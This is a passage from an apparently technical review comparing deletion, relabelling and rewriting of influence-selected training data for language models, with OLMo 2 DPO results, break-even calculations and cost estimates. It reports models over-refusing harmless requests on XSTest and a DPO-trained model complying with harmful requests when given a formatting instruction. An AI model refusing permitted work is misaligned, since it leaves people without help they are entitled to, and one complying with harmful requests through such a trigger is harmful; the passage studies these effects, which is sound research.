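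Luo and colleagues interpret this as refusal of harmless requests. They are probably right, since the same model refused more harmful requests on all five safety tests. But the score cannot measure over-refusal alone, because training the model to comply with requests also lowered it to 0.252. A second score, on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, rose from 0.644 to 0.764, although over-refusal should have lowered it. The evidence that over-refusal increased is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increased.

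### What switching damages

Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained OLMo 2 models on mathematics, instruction following and XSTest. They scored XSTest as the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. The table gives results for 30,000 pairs, with the top-ranked pairs chosen by the activation vector.

| Training | Mathematics | Instruction following | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
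| Before DPO | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| DPO on unchanged data | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| Delete random pairs | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
| Delete top-ranked pairs | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| Switch random pairs | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |
| Switch top-ranked pairs | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Deletion had no measurable effect on mathematics or instruction following. Switching lowered the mathematics score by about four points, whether or not the pairs were well chosen. If switching 8% of the pairs cancels about 16% of DPO's effect, it should remove about 16% of the 18.7 points that DPO added, or three points. The observed loss is close to that, given that each score has a standard error of over one point. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from weakening DPO in general.

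The increase in refusals is less certain. All 24 models in the main comparison refused harmless requests more often than the original DPO model, including one trained after deleting only 3,000 random pairs, under 1% of the data. The original model's refusal rate may have been low by chance.

### Why a wrong rewrite costs more than a wrong deletion

If a developer deletes a good example by mistake, the model loses only what it couldn't learn from other examples, which is often very little. A bad rewrite causes the same loss and also trains the model on an error.

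Evidence for this difference comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which compares examples that models learn at different stages of training. Corrupting the kinds of examples the model had already learned made it forget some of what it knew. Its loss rose, then fell at about the same rate as before, without making up for the rise. The paper suggests that giving such examples less weight, without corrupting them, need not slow further learning. Corrupting examples that the model was not yet ready to learn made almost no difference. A bad rewrite should therefore do the most harm to what the model already does well.

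Deletion can also have side effects. Filtering alone may have made Maini and colleagues' model less safe. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), however, models whose training data was filtered by individual token rather than by whole document generalised better from refusal training than an unfiltered model.

### How accurate a selector must be

Relabelling is equivalent to deleting an example and adding a new one in its place. It beats removal only if the new examples are worth adding on average. Suppose that each correct example improves the model by $v$ and each wrong one damages it by $h$. If a share $a$ of the new labels are correct, relabelling beats removal when

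$$av>(1-a)h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>\frac{h}{h+v}.$$

For example, let $v=1$ and $h=2$, and suppose there are only two classes, so flipping a wrong label always corrects it. Removing a bad example gains 2, and removing a good one loses 1. Relabelling a bad example gains 3, because it removes the harm and adds a correct example, but relabelling a good one loses 3.

If 60 of 100 flagged examples are bad, removal gains $120-40=80$ and relabelling gains $180-120=60$. If 70 are bad, removal gains 110 and relabelling gains 120. The two gains are equal when two thirds of the flagged examples are bad.

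Not intervening is also an option. The table shows which option is best, depending on what share of the flagged examples are bad.

| Harm of a wrong example, relative to the value of a correct one | Do nothing | Remove | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or equal | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| Twice | Below 33% | 33% to 67% | Above 67% |
| Nine times | Below 10% | 10% to 90% | Above 90% |

Removal is the better choice over a wide range when correct examples are plentiful, because one more adds little and $v$ is therefore small. If correct examples are scarce, as with the children in Koh and Liang's hospital data, $v$ is large and removal is never the best choice.

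In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), about half of the examples that the method relabelled in one dataset with 30% label noise had been correct to begin with. This is close to the break-even point if changing a correct label does as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. Removal and relabelling performed about equally well, and neither improved accuracy.

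Selection methods differ widely in accuracy, which affects whether rewriting the selected examples is better than removing them. In Rosser and Lee's financial-advice test, 97.3% of the examples selected by the language-model judge were risky advice, compared with 70.8% for EK-FAC. Suppose that rewriting a risky example would have produced a good one and rewriting a harmless example would have produced a bad one. Rewriting the judge's selection would then be better than removing it unless a bad example did over 36 times as much harm as a good one did good. For EK-FAC, the limit is 2.4 times.

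These figures are flattering because half of the data was risky advice. If only 10% had been risky, and each selector still flagged the same share of the risky examples and the same share of the harmless ones, risky advice would make up 80% of the judge's selection but only 21% of EK-FAC's. When people checked 100 flagged pairs from real preference data for Min and colleagues, they found that 47 were the wrong way round and 38 were correct. Ignoring ties, switching all the flagged pairs would beat deleting them only if a wrong pair did less than 1.24 times as much harm as a correct pair did good.

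A developer can also make the selector stricter. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained several classifiers and removed examples that the classifiers got wrong. Removing an example only when all the classifiers got it wrong kept more good data but missed more bad data than removing it when a majority did. Brodley and Friedl recommend the unanimous rule when data is scarce and the majority rule when it is abundant. The break-even calculation suggests combining the rules by relabelling examples that every classifier gets wrong and deleting those that only a majority gets wrong.

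For written answers, the new answer must suit its prompt. Replacing a good answer with another good one wastes money but does not train the model on an error, so a selector with low accuracy is acceptable if the new answers are reliable. Stock refusals do not meet this condition, because refusing is wrong for any prompt the model could have answered.

The calculation also assumes that effects are additive and that correct labels always help. The second assumption can be wrong, since Kong and colleagues improved a digit classifier by flipping labels that were presumably correct.

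### What the work costs

A developer pays to rank the examples, produce and check the changes, and retrain the model. Xiao and Aranguri report the cost of ranking their 378,341 preference pairs, assuming $2.50 an hour for an H100, a processor commonly used to train language models. Ranking cost $30 with the activation vector (12 hours), $320 with gradients (128 hours) and $500 with the language-model judge.

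The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector. That involved generating 8,000 prompts and sampling 100 responses to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from the models before and after DPO. A language model then graded the resulting responses, about 3.2 million in total, to find the 150 prompts used for the vector. If grading each response cost as much as grading an answer in the preference data, the total would be about $2,100. The judge's ranking needs no such prompts, so it may have been cheaper overall for a single behaviour.

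The comparison changes if the developer wants to investigate several behaviours, because the activations for each pair do not depend on the behaviour. The developer can store them and reuse them for every new ranking. A judge would have to process the data again for each new behaviour, unless the developer had asked about all of them the first time.

EK-FAC takes more computation. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200s, a more powerful processor, to score 25,000 examples. At the same rate, 378,341 examples would take about 240 H200-hours. This is only a rough comparison because the two datasets contain different kinds of text.

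Changing the data can take almost no work, since switching a pair requires no new text and stock replies require very little. Checking the changes takes longer. At one minute per example, a reviewer would need about 27 hours for 1,600 rewritten answers and 500 hours for 30,000 switched pairs. Neither paper describes checking every change.

Removing data also requires accurate labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that good labels are expensive, partly because a model that learns efficiently may pick up unwanted material from the few examples a filter misses.

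Retraining is the main obstacle to research on these methods. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat all of DPO for every intervention, and they report 40 such runs in their tables. They give this as a reason for studying only one behaviour in depth. A developer who has already chosen an intervention needs only one new run, but computing attribution scores still requires a trained model. Developers can examine the data with a judge or keyword search before any training, as long as they know what to look for.

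### How effects change during training

Luo and colleagues describe the effects of rewriting as persistent, but they measured them only within a single pass through 64,000 examples (about 500 updates). At the ten points where they tested abstention, the early effect of rewriting the helpful end often shrank, while the early effect of rewriting the harmful end tended to grow.

An effect can shrink even if the model has not forgotten what it learned. Luo and colleagues measured each effect as the difference from a model trained on the original data for the same number of updates, so the gap can also close because that model catches up. This is a particular concern in the safety experiment, because the original data already contained examples written to teach safe behaviour. That experiment ended while safety scores were still rising, so rewriting may have helped the model learn to refuse sooner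 but made little difference to the level it would have reached with longer training.

The effect of the small edits in *Infusion* also faded with longer retraining, even though the edited images stayed in the data. Rosser and colleagues had computed the edits for a nearly finished classifier, and retraining for up to ten passes can move the model far from that state. The effect of a rewritten answer depends less on the starting model, because the new lesson is explicit in the text.

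Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good evidence that their edits would survive full pretraining or the later stages of training. They suggest that extending influence functions to cover the whole training process could let researchers compute edits designed to survive it, but they leave this to future work.

### Whether effects survive later stages

Language models usually go through several stages of training, so a change made in one stage has to survive the next. No one appears to have published a test of whether the effects of training on influence-selected examples, whether relabelled, rewritten or switched, survive a further stage. Luo and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and Xiao and Aranguri stopped after DPO.

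Refusals learned in one training stage may weaken in the next, as happened when DPO taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Xiao and Aranguri found that the 32-billion-parameter version complied with 25% of such requests after DPO when they came with a formatting instruction. A developer who rewrote fine-tuning answers to teach refusal could therefore lose some of the benefit unless they also corrected the preference data.

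Results at the end of one training stage may not show which intervention will last longest. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on general web text, then on text about music, and then on a third dataset. It compared pairs of models that differed only in whether the first stage also included music data. The benefit of this early exposure on music text right after the second stage did not predict the benefit after the third. Similarly, rewriting might work better than removal just after fine-tuning but lose that advantage with further training.

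The same experiments suggest that a durability test can be short, because the methods' ranking emerged early in the third stage and stayed the same until the end. Researchers could therefore take models trained with the influential examples deleted, rewritten or left unchanged, give each the same short period of further training, and measure abstention and precision again.

Such tests do exist for pretraining data. Tice and colleagues added documents and O'Brien and colleagues filtered them, and in both cases the effects outlasted further training. O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as resistance and do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will stop people who have little data of their own.
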